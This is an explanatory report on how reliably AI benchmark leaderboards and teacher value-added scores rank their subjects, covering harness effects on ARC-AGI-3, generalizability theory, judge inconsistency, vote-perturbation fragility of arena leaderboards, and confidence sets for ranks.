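| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The Standard scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal 2026), which also gives adapter scores for Astra and Argon. The 97.7 percent for Fable comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model and doesn't mention the harness. Fable's figure is very probably an adapter score, because the figures listed for Astra and Argon match their adapter scores.

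Fable leads Astra by 10.9 points in the Standard harness but trails by 2.3 points with the adapters. Both models gain at least 16.5 points from the change, but the order flips because Astra gains 13.2 points more than Fable. The 2.3-point gap may mean little, since both scores are close to the maximum.

Both rankings can be right. ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under one minimal, neutral interface, while the adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. The adapter score should matter more to a company that will use Astra through OpenAI's own products, but a company that plans to put a model into its own simple software may learn more from the Standard score.

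The harness can also change how much a model's other settings matter. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapter.

### How generalizability theory works

Generalizability theory is a statistical method that splits score variation by source and computes reliability for a stated claim. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in a 1972 book on measuring behavior. Language testers have long used it to study how scores vary between raters and tasks, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on applying it to language models.

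An evaluator first decides what to rank, such as models or complete systems. Even "model" needs a definition. Hardy and colleagues, for example, count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

The evaluator then decides which conditions the claim should cover. If the claim is that model A is better than model B at customer service, the order should hold for other customer-service tasks and in other reasonable scaffolds. If the claim is only that A did better on last week's test, the order doesn't need to hold anywhere else. A model's *universe score* is the average score it would get over all the conditions the claim covers, and the evaluator wants to know how well the observed scores reflect it.

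The next step is to split the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source. For models tested on several items in several scaffolds, they are:

| Component | What it captures | Can it change the order of models? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models do better throughout | This is the signal |
| Item | Some items are harder for every model | No |
| Scaffold | Some scaffolds help every model equally | No |
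| Item by scaffold | Some scaffolds suit certain items, whatever the model | No |
| Model by item | Some models are unusually good at certain items | Yes |
| Model by scaffold | Some models do unusually well in certain scaffolds | Yes |
| Residual | Chance, and anything the other components miss | Yes |

If all the models face the same items and scaffolds, the effects in the rows marked "no" cancel when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Only an interaction with the thing being ranked, such as a scaffold that helps one model more than another, can then change the order. If a leaderboard runs model A only in a good scaffold and model B only in a poor one, the scaffold's general effect can change their order too.

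The *generalizability coefficient* is the reliability of a ranking for a stated claim. For ranking models, Hardy and colleagues calculate it as:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_M}{V_M + \dfrac{V_{MS}}{n_S} + \dfrac{V_{MI}}{n_I} + \dfrac{V_R}{n_S\, n_I}}$$

V stands for variance, M for model, S for scaffold, I for item and R for the residual. The number of scaffolds is n_S and the number of items is n_I. Testing in more scaffolds averages out the model-by-scaffold differences, and testing on more items averages out the model-by-item differences. Both also reduce the residual.

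Agent tests often record only a pass or a fail, so Hardy and colleagues measure the variances in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of passing to the chance of failing. On this scale, a 50 percent chance of passing is 0, a 73 percent chance is 1 and an 88 percent chance is 2. The residual variance is fixed at π²/3, or about 3.3.

### A worked example

Suppose the variance between models is 1, the model-by-scaffold variance is 0.5, the model-by-item variance is 2 and the residual is 3.3. A model one standard deviation above average would then pass 73 percent of the time on a task that the average model passes half the time. With one scaffold and 100 items, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.02 + 0.033), or 0.64.

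The last column of the table below converts reliability into the chance that a comparison puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the universe scores and the errors are both normally distributed, this chance is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π, with the angle in radians.

| Scaffolds | Items | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 | 80% |
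| 3 | 33 | 0.79 | 85% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.83 | 87% |

Even an unlimited number of items barely makes the ranking more reliable, because every item runs in the same scaffold. A model that happens to suit that scaffold has the same advantage on every item. Using three scaffolds with 33 items each takes 99 runs per model, one fewer than the design in the top row, and gives a much more reliable ranking.

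Now suppose a company has already chosen its scaffold and only wants the best model for it. A model that suits the scaffold is better for this company, so the 0.5 counts as signal instead of error. With one scaffold and 100 items, the same test results that gave a reliability of 0.64 now give (1 + 0.5) / 1.553, or 0.97, and about 94 percent of model pairs come out in the right order.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same scaffold. This cancels the scaffold's general effect, so no model benefits from having better software around it. But n_S in the formula is still 1, so the model-by-scaffold variance stays at full size. The Standard scores are therefore good evidence about how models compare in that harness, but weaker evidence about how they would compare in others.

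Kishore's tutorial shows the same effect when language models do the scoring. Its data are simulated, so the true variances are known. Three language models grade 120 messages in which English learners ask a professor for more time. Each model grades every message five times with each of four wordings of the same instructions, for 7,200 ratings in total.

When the same model grades the messages again with the same wording, the ratings agree closely, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. Most studies check only this, according to Kishore. But a single rating has a reliability of only 0.74 if the claim is that any suitable model and wording would order the messages the same way. Five ratings from one model with one wording raise that reliability to 0.78, whereas four ratings, from two models with two wordings each, raise it to 0.88.

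Kishore also built a bias into the simulation. The language models reward long messages more than human raters do, by 0.23 points on a six-point scale for each standard deviation of length. Because all three models share the bias, it counts as signal and makes the scores look more reliable. The models' average grades still pass the usual checks of agreement with human raters, and the bias shows up only when Kishore compares the gap between model and human grades with message length.

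### The same choice in teacher rankings

McCaffrey and colleagues' two measures for teachers seem to suit different claims, though this is an inference. Their reliability measure counts the temporary part of a score as signal, so it suits a claim about how much one class gained in one year. Their stability measure counts only the persistent part, which suits a claim about the same teacher's later classes. In the earlier example, a district that pays a bonus for last year's gains could reasonably cite the reliability of 0.5, but a district deciding on tenure needs the stability of about 0.3.

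Some of the argument between critics and defenders may come from mixing up these claims. Baker and colleagues object that scores change a lot from year to year. This counts heavily against using one year's score to decide tenure, but less against using it to find out which classes did well last year. Even then, the part of a score that doesn't last includes luck, such as whether a class has a disruptive pupil, so a district would be rewarding some teachers for things they didn't control.

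A district that moves its highest-scoring teachers to struggling schools relies on the broader claim that a teacher's score would hold up in a different school. For that claim, teacher-by-school variance counts as error, much like model-by-scaffold variance. A district whose teachers never changed schools could not measure the teacher-by-school variance directly.

### Evidence from agent leaderboards

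Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 runs from 22 agent benchmarks, with tasks such as navigating websites, fixing software and handling customer requests. Nine of the benchmarks and 29,923 of the runs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 come from a collection called the Harbor Index, which the researchers analyzed separately to check their findings.

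On the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed systems and between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the underlying models. By the bell-curve formula, a reliability of 0.15 means that about 63 percent of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50 percent by chance. A buyer who wants one of the tested systems can therefore trust the order on any of these benchmarks much more than a buyer who wants a model to use in another scaffold. Hardy and colleagues found the scores themselves less reliable than the rankings on every benchmark.

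They also measured how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree between two scaffolds, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was lowest on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, at 0.15, with a 95 percent interval from 0.004 to 0.58. It was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific computing, at 0.85, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.95. Both intervals are wide, but they don't overlap, so the benchmarks seem to differ in how much the scaffold affects the ranking.

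The evidence is thinner for some of the other benchmarks. None of the nine had more than three scaffolds. The leaderboard for USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, had 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 model-scaffold pairs, so just one model ran in both. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 models did. With so little overlap, the estimates for these benchmarks must depend heavily on the assumptions in Hardy and colleagues' statistical model.

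A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its total score much. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84 percent probability that success on particular tasks varies more with the scaffold than with the model. For overall performance, they could not tell whether models or scaffolds differed more. Two scaffolds with equal total scores may therefore suit different kinds of work.

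As in the worked example, adding tasks would improve reliability only slightly. Hardy and colleagues calculated that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks, reliability would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could get above 0.75 this way.

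Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks helped much more, at least for the claim that one model is better than another across varied agent tasks. Some models do unusually well on a particular benchmark, and more tasks from that benchmark repeat the advantage. If N is the total number of tasks per scaffold and n_B is the number of benchmarks (B) that supply them, the error variance is:

$$\text{error} = \frac{V_{MS}}{n_S} + \frac{V_{MB} + V_{MBS}/n_S}{n_B} + \frac{V_{MI} + V_R/n_S}{N}$$

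If n_B rises while N stays the same, only the middle term shrinks, and reliability improves without extra runs. Hardy and colleagues estimated that moving from one benchmark to nine, with the same number of tasks, would raise reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The calculation assumes that the benchmarks are about equally informative and that adding one takes no extra setup work.

The leaderboard's runs on the nine benchmarks cost over $47,000 in total. Hardy and colleagues estimate that a more even spread of tasks would give a similarly reliable ranking for about $19,000. With about 14 tasks per benchmark, the cost would fall to $8,144 and the reliability to about 0.71.

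They checked their pooled ranking against results on four agent benchmarks that they had left out of the analysis. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The pooled ranking had an average tau of 0.79, or about 89 percent of pairs in the same order. Ranking models by a simple average of benchmark scores gave 0.46, or about 73 percent. The pooled ranking did better on all four benchmarks, but three of the comparisons involved only six or seven models.

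Even in the pooled analysis, the order of many neighboring models was close to a coin toss. The coefficients also apply only to the models in the data and would be lower for a group of models closer in ability.

### Choosing a claim to get a better number

An obvious objection is that evaluators can report a higher reliability coefficient just by choosing a different claim. In the worked example, a developer could report 0.97 instead of 0.64 without running another test. In Kishore's simulation, the reliability of the average grade from four wordings and three models rises from 0.93 to 0.98 if the claim covers only those three models. Kishore accepts the higher figure for the narrower claim, but wants every report to state its claim.

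A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 shows how the problem can arise. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent in the official harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score partly to the harness, which discarded the model's reasoning and cut off older parts of the conversation. OpenAI reran the test with software that kept the reasoning and summarized long conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the company argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize answered that its standard settings kept comparisons between developers fair.

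OpenAI had a good reason for its settings, since ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex manage memory the same way. Its result is therefore useful evidence about the products people use. But OpenAI made this argument after seeing a bad score, and it might not have examined the harness so closely if the score had been good. In September, ARC Prize said it would report and clearly label results from both harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now explains the two, although the foundation's plain list of results still shows a single unlabeled number for each model.

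The usual reply to the objection is that evaluators must choose the claim before testing. Hardy and colleagues recommend first deciding what a score or ranking should mean, mainly so that evaluators spend their budget on the right kind of test. This would also prevent a developer from looking at several coefficients and reporting the best one.

The rule does not prevent a developer from committing in advance to a narrow claim that suits it. A company could announce before testing that it will rank models only in its own scaffold, and then truthfully report a reliability of 0.97. That figure would be useful to a customer who buys the model with the scaffold, but little help to a regulator deciding whether to approve a model that thousands of businesses will build into their own software. It therefore makes sense for the person making the decision to set the claim, rather than the developer.

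Evaluators could also publish the variance components with the ranking, so that readers could use the formula to calculate the coefficient for a different claim. In the worked example, four variances are enough to calculate the coefficients 0.64, 0.83 and 0.97. Hardy and colleagues have released their code and data, so a buyer with some statistical training can already do this for the benchmarks they studied.

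## How much of the movement in ranks is chance

In the Florida school districts that McCaffrey and colleagues studied, only about a third of the teachers in the top fifth one year were in the top fifth again the next year. Some of the rest may have taught less well in the second year, while others may have taught just as well but had a class that happened to do worse on the test.

### Five Florida districts

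McCaffrey and colleagues studied mathematics teachers in Dade, Duval, Hillsborough, Orange and Palm Beach counties from 2000–01 to 2004–05. They calculated a separate score for each teacher in each year and compared scores from consecutive years. The correlations were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 for elementary teachers and 0.3 to 0.7 for middle school teachers, who usually teach several classes a day and so have more pupils.

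The researchers left out teachers with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year because those scores were very imprecise. With fewer than five pupils, the standard error was close to half a pupil standard deviation or more. For elementary teachers with at least 15 pupils, it was about 0.13 pupil standard deviations in two of the three versions of the calculation. Even an error of 0.13 is large compared with the differences between teachers. If one teacher's true effect is 0.1 of a pupil standard deviation higher than another's, and both scores have that standard error, the weaker teacher would still get the higher score about 29 percent of the time.

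McCaffrey and colleagues split the variation in teachers' scores into persistent (P), temporary (C) and sampling-error (E) parts. They estimated sampling error from the standard errors and counted any other year-to-year variation in a teacher's scores as temporary. Sampling error made up roughly 30 to 60 percent of the variation in scores. Of the rest, the persistent part was about half for elementary teachers and 70 percent for middle school teachers.

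These percentages describe differences between scores, not movement from one year to the next. The persistent part doesn't change from year to year, so sampling error's share of the movement is E / (C + E). The table below shows the five districts' average figures for each version of the calculation, and the share they give.

| Version of the calculation | School | P | C | E | Sampling error's share of the movement |
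|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score gains, adjusted for pupils' background | Elementary | 26% | 35% | 39% | 52% |
| | Middle | 35% | 24% | 40% | 62% |
| Scores, adjusted for last year's score and background | Elementary | 38% | 32% | 30% | 48% |
| | Middle | 54% | 24% | 22% | 47% |
| Score gains, compared with the same pupils' gains in other years | Elementary | 22% | 26% | 52% | 67% |
| | Middle | 28% | 10% | 61% | 86% |

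Sampling error therefore accounts for about half of the movement in some versions and most of it in others. The last version is the noisiest because it estimates a separate term for each pupil, which leaves less information about the teachers. The middle version gives the most stable scores, but McCaffrey and colleagues suspect some of that stability comes from teachers getting similar pupils every year.

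The temporary part includes luck as well as changes in teaching. Changes in teachers' experience, degrees and training explained less than 1 percent of it in elementary schools and 2 to 7 percent in middle schools, so a district could not have predicted much of it from its personnel files.

### Movement between fifths

If the scores follow a bell curve, their stability, P / (P + C + E), determines how many teachers change places. The table shows where teachers from the bottom fifth would be a year later. The San Diego row gives actual results for 941 teachers from a study by Koedel and Betts, as reported in Loeb and Candelaria's *How Stable Are Value-Added Estimates Across Years, Subjects and Student Groups?*

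| | Bottom fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Top fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability 0 (pure chance) | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Stability 0.3 | 32% | 24% | 19% | 15% | 10% |
| San Diego | 43% | 29% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| Stability 0.7 | 56% | 26% | 12% | 5% | 1% |

At a stability of 0.3, a quarter of the lowest-ranked teachers would be in the top two fifths a year later, compared with 6 percent at a stability of 0.7.

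The San Diego figures depend on how the scores are calculated. When Koedel and Betts scored the same teachers by comparing them only within their own schools and adding a term for each pupil, 30 percent of the bottom fifth stayed there instead of 43 percent, and 31 percent rose to the top two fifths.

McCaffrey and colleagues also summarize two studies that ranked teachers in quarters, where chance alone would keep 25 percent in place. In a Tennessee district, 40 percent of the bottom quarter and nearly 50 percent of the top quarter stayed where they were. In Chicago the figures were 36 and 57 percent. In all three places, more teachers stayed at the top than at the bottom, whereas the shares would be equal if scores followed a bell curve. A low rank may therefore be weaker evidence than a high one, which would matter for dismissals, but the Florida results don't show this pattern consistently.

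### Averaging over several years

Averaging a teacher's scores over n years leaves the persistent part unchanged and divides the other two parts by n:

$$\text{Stability over } n \text{ years} = \frac{P}{P + (C + E)/n}$$

If the stability of one year's scores is 0.3, P is 0.3 and C + E is 0.7. Averaging two years of scores halves C + E to 0.35, so stability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46. With three years it is 0.56.

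The table also gives the chance that the scores put two randomly chosen teachers in the right order, calculated with the bell-curve formula used earlier for models. The last figure is how much a district would gain by giving tenure only to teachers above some cutoff, as a share of what it would gain if it knew every teacher's persistent effect. McCaffrey and colleagues show that this share is the square root of stability.

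| Years averaged | Stability | Pairs in the right order | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 68% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.46 | 74% | 68% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 77% | 75% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 81% | 83% |
| 21 | 0.90 | 90% | 95% |

A second year of data improves stability the most. In Florida, two-year averages had a stability of about 0.45 for elementary teachers and 0.56 for middle school teachers. A third year would raise these to about 0.55 and 0.66. If one year of data has a stability of 0.3, reaching 0.9 would take 21 years, more than half of most teachers' careers.

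The formula may overstate the reliability of long averages, because it treats one year's temporary changes as unrelated to the next year's. If a teacher slowly improves or declines, her old scores are a weaker guide to her present teaching. Loeb and Candelaria cite one study in which a second year of data raised the correlation with later scores from 0.4 to 0.6, and another in which additional years, up to six, added only a little. McCaffrey and colleagues found signs of this drift in some counties, but a calculation that left it out usually fitted the data at least as well.

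Averaging can also hide a real change, such as a teacher's recovery after a bad year. Matthew Di Carlo, in the post republished by NEPC, argues that even a perfect value-added measure would change from year to year, because teachers really do better in some years than in others and pupils can get different scores on the same test taken twice. He adds that a stable measure can be useless, as when a busy principal gives every teacher the same rating two years in a row.

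In other jobs, workers' performance itself changes over time. McCaffrey and colleagues cite a study of sewing machine operators, whose output is easy to count. Their hourly piece-rate earnings correlated at 0.92 from one week to the next, but at only 0.55 over 23 weeks. Measurement error can explain little of that decline, because it would have lowered the one-week correlation too. Even if a district measured teachers' performance accurately, their ranks would therefore still change from year to year.

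### Two models on one benchmark

Sampling error affects benchmark scores in the same way. Suppose model A would solve 70 percent of all the tasks of a certain kind and model B would solve 72 percent. If a tester draws 500 of these tasks at random, each model's score has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, which is about as large as the difference between the models.

If each model gets its own 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference is √(2.05² + 2.01²), or about 2.9 points. Model A, the weaker one, then comes out ahead about 24 percent of the time. If both models get the same tasks, part of the error cancels. With a correlation r between the two models' results on a task, the standard error of the difference is:

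$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is about 2.0 points, and the order reverses about 16 percent of the time.

| Tasks | Reversals with separate tasks | Reversals with the same tasks (correlation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 66 | 40% | 36% |
| 500 | 24% | 16% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

A two-point lead on a benchmark of 66 tasks shows which model is better at tasks of that kind hardly more reliably than a coin toss, but the same lead on 5,000 tasks is good evidence. When both models take the same tasks, reducing the chance of a reversal to 1 percent takes about 2,800 tasks for a two-point difference and about 11,000 for a one-point difference, because the number of tasks needed grows with the square of the precision.

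### Repeating the judging

When a language model grades the answers, the grading itself can add chance variation. Ayyagari (2026) measured this variation in *Pinned and Still Unstable*. He generated one set of answers from ten models and had four judge models each grade the full set ten times. The judges ran at temperature zero, which people often expect to make a model's output repeatable. On two of the benchmarks, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts), each judge compared a model's answer with one from a fixed older model.

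When the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was run twice on Arena-Hard, it gave different verdicts on 4.9 percent of comparisons. Over repeated runs, the verdict changed at least once on 12.5 percent of comparisons, and on those, two runs disagreed about 40 percent of the time.

These reversals mostly averaged out over hundreds of prompts. The judge's top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, on both benchmarks. Some models in the middle of the ranking swapped places. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, which were almost tied on AlpacaEval, changed order in four of the ten runs.

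Other judges produced less stable rankings. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged Arena-Hard, the top three models differed in more than half of all pairs of runs. Only 0.13 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between two runs, but its top five still differed in at least 36 percent of pairs. Two models were nearly tied for fifth place, so a few changed verdicts were enough to swap them. A company that shortlisted the top five would have been choosing between those two largely by chance.

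Ayyagari then used a bootstrap to estimate how the ranking would change with different prompts. He drew a new set of prompts at random from the existing ones, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculated the ranking. He did this 20,000 times and called two neighboring models indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95 percent of the draws. The table shows how many of the nine neighboring pairs were indistinguishable for the main judge.

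| What varies | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's verdicts only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| The prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Adding the judge's inconsistency to the effect of the prompts doesn't change the number of neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard that are unresolved. Most would remain unresolved even with a perfectly consistent judge. Running the judge ten times and averaging its verdicts would make the scores steadier, but it wouldn't show much more about which model is better on new prompts.

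### New versions of the same questions

In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on several versions of the same school mathematics problems. They turned 248 questions into templates in nine languages, so a program could change the names and numbers without changing the reasoning. For their ranking test, they also added an irrelevant sentence to each problem.

Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked third on the original questions, with 85.4 percent, but seventh on the average of five new versions, with 70.1 percent. Thirteen of the 18 models changed rank. Most of this movement probably comes from changing the test rather than chance. The new versions were harder, partly because of the irrelevant sentence, and some models may have seen the original questions in training.

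The effect of chance is easier to see by comparing averages over different numbers of new versions:

| Model | Original questions | Average of 3 versions | Average of 5 | Average of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4th | 3rd | 3rd | 3rd |
| GPT-5 | 6th | 5th | 4th | 4th |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7th | 4th | 5th | 6th |
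| GPT-OSS 120B | 10th | 7th | 6th | 5th |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3rd | 6th | 7th | 7th |

Going from three versions of each question to five moved four models by one place each. Going from five to ten swapped only DeepSeek V3 and GPT-OSS 120B, whose scores were 0.1 points apart both times. The top three never changed. Xu and colleagues recommend at least five versions, which seems enough for this group of models except where two are practically tied. But every version uses the same 248 templates, so the test doesn't show how far the ranks would move with entirely new problems.

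### Using fewer items on a safety benchmark

A ranking can also stay the same with much less data if the models' scores are far enough apart. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tests how well models moderate content by having them decide whether to flag each item as unsafe, using about 200 items from each of seven existing safety benchmarks. Hu ranked five models by F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal weight to flagging and not flagging, then repeated the ranking 200 times on random subsets of the items.

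With 50 items per benchmark, the models ranked in the same order as with all the items in 92 percent of the draws. With 100 items, the order was the same in every draw. The five models scored 0.82, 0.79, 0.73, 0.64 and 0.44, so even the closest two were about three points apart. Llama 3.1 8B, in last place, flagged 85 percent of the harmless items, while OLMo 2 7B missed 54 percent of the harmful ones. Differences this large can be detected without thousands of items. Each model's main fault, whether false alarms or misses, was also the same in every draw.

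The ranking by calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, was less steady than the ranking by F1. With 50 items per benchmark, its average rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.87, compared with 0.99 for F1. A safety benchmark with enough items to rank models reliably on one measure can therefore have too few for another.

Hu's method makes the rankings look somewhat steadier than they would be on new items, because it compares each subset with the full set that contains it. A 100-item subset is half of the full 200 items, so the two rankings share much of their sampling error.

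### Changing a few votes

Vote-based leaderboards can look much more fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or about two in 60,000, could change the leader on Chatbot Arena.

The method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most rather than a random selection, and fits the ratings again to check that the order changes. Every reversal found this way is therefore real, although the method can miss some.

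In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the method to reversing votes and adding new ones. The table shows the fewest changes they found that would replace the leader.

| Data | Votes | Votes to remove | Votes to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 5 (0.01%) | 3 (0.01%) |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 (0.17%) | 25 (0.08%) |
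| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 179 (1.70%) | 12 (0.11%) |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 46 (1.37%) |

On all three arenas, reversing far fewer than 1 percent of the votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. The top rank on MT-Bench was harder to change. Huang and colleagues think this is likely because MT-Bench uses expert voters and carefully written prompts, but a larger lead would also make the top model harder to overtake.

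When Oyarhoseini and colleagues altered 30 randomly chosen votes in the Chatbot Arena data, the ranking of the 64 models barely changed. Even reversing 30 carefully chosen votes switched the order of less than 1 percent of model pairs. These studies therefore measure how close the models are to each other, and how easily someone could tamper with the ranking, more than how far the ranks would move by chance.

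A lead can be safe from sampling error even if changing a small share of the votes would reverse it. Suppose A beats B by 501 votes to 499. Reversing two votes would change the winner, and so might a new sample of 1,000 voters, because chance typically moves each total by about 16 votes. Now suppose A wins by 51,000 to 49,000. Reversing 1,001 votes, or about 1 percent, would still change the winner, so a group of fake voters could put B ahead. But chance typically moves each total by only about 160 votes, so a new sample of 100,000 voters from the same population would almost never put B ahead.

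Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, under which the lower-ranked model had to finish far enough ahead that the two confidence intervals didn't overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. On Chatbot Arena, reversing one vote was enough to swap the nearly tied models in 22nd and 23rd place, but meeting the stricter standard took 12 reversed votes.

### Confidence sets for ranks

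Arena shows near-ties by giving each model a range of possible ranks, called its rank spread. *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement across Countries* (Mogstad, Romano and colleagues, 2020) develops a general method for calculating such ranges, and *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies it to language models.

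The method starts with a confidence interval for the difference between each pair of models. If the interval excludes zero, one model is clearly better. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models clearly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number clearly worse than it. Suppose five models take a test on which only differences of more than four points are clear:

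| Model | Score | Clearly better models | Clearly worse models | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | none | C, D, E | 1 to 2 |
| B | 79 | none | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| C | 76 | A | E | 2 to 4 |
| D | 73 | A, B | E | 3 to 4 |
| E | 65 | A, B, C, D | none | 5 |

A buyer who wants the best model can rule out C, D and E but can't yet choose between A and B.

A confidence interval for the difference between two models' scores can show that one model is better even when their separate intervals overlap. Suppose two models score 70 and 74 percent on the same 1,000 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Their separate 95 percent intervals overlap, running from 67.2 to 72.8 and from 71.3 to 76.7. But the interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points, so the second model is clearly better. A leaderboard that treats overlapping intervals as ties would wrongly list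 these two models as tied.

Comparing many models increases the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all 20 were equally good, separate tests with a 5 percent error rate would find about nine or ten differences on average. The intervals have to be wider for the whole table to be right. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes marginal sets, each of which contains its model's true rank 95 percent of the time, from simultaneous sets, which are all correct at once 95 percent of the time. A developer who chose one model in advance can use the narrower marginal set, but a buyer who picks the winner after seeing the table needs the simultaneous sets.

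*csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) provides free software for both kinds, and for a third that lists every candidate that could belong among the best few. The third suits a buyer drawing up a shortlist. Leaderboards keep growing, and the more often people check them, the more likely they are to see a false lead produced by chance. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) develops rank intervals that remain valid however often people check.

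The confidence sets are more informative for some rankings than for others. When Mogstad and colleagues ranked developed countries by pupils' test results, their conclusions about the best and worst countries held up fairly well. They also ranked American areas by how far children rise above their parents' incomes. The sets were small for the 50 most populous areas but much less informative when the ranking covered every area, or when it compared counties or neighborhoods. Teacher rankings are probably more like the neighborhood rankings, since a district has hundreds of teachers, many with similar scores, and little data on each. A leaderboard of a few well-tested models should be more like the ranking of countries, unless the models are nearly equal.

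### One class a year

The averaging formula applies to test items as well as years. A 100-item benchmark with a reliability of 0.3 would reach 0.9 if it were lengthened to 2,100 similar items, and a tester could run them all as soon as they were written. A teacher with one class a year would need 21 years of data for the same improvement.

A fixed version of a model also doesn't get better or worse from year to year, as a teacher can. If a tester repeats the same kind of test under the same conditions, nearly all the movement in ranks should therefore be chance. This is an inference, and it holds only while the developer doesn't change the model. In Florida, by contrast, up to half of the movement in teachers' ranks was not chance. Adding test items also can't remove an advantage that a model gets from one particular scaffold.

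Loeb and Candelaria advise using value-added scores for relatively low-stakes decisions that a district can reconsider when it has another year's results. Waiting leaves another class with a possibly weak teacher for a year, but deciding early risks the kinds of mistakes whose rates Schochet and Chiang estimated in 2010. A company choosing between two models with similar scores can usually avoid this dilemma by testing both on more of its own tasks before it buys.

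## Whether a different test gives a different order

A longer test reduces sampling error, but the extra items are usually of the same kind. A state could rank teachers almost perfectly by how well their pupils answer multiple-choice reading questions, and the order might still change if the pupils wrote essays instead. Language model benchmarks have the same problem, and two benchmarks for the same skill can also differ in how they format the prompt, extract the answer from a response and score it.

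Chance alone makes two tests disagree to some extent. If their chance errors are unrelated, the correlation between their scores is:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Two tests that measure exactly the same skill will correlate at √(R₁R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are their reliabilities. If each test has a reliability of 0.5, they will correlate at only 0.5. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that two tests measure different things.

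### Teachers on different tests

Papay (2011), in *Different Tests, Different Answers*, calculated value-added scores for the same teachers from three reading tests used in a large urban district. The rank correlations between teachers' scores on different tests ranged from 0.15 to 0.58. If the scores follow a bell curve, two tests would put about 55 percent of pairs of teachers in the same order at a correlation of 0.15 and about 70 percent at 0.58, compared with 50 percent by chance.

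The tests differed somewhat in content, scale and which pupils took them, but Papay found that these differences did not explain the disagreement. Measurement error and the timing of the tests contributed much more. A gain measured from spring to spring includes the summer before the teacher met her pupils, while a gain measured from fall to fall includes the summer after they left her class. Either way, her score includes the summer losses that Baker and colleagues pointed out, even though she was not teaching the pupils then.

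If each test had a reliability of about 0.5, chance error alone could explain a correlation near the top of Papay's range. It could not easily explain a correlation of 0.15, which would imply a true correlation of only 0.3. Some chance events, such as having a disruptive pupil, also affect a class's scores on every test and so inflate the correlation between tests.

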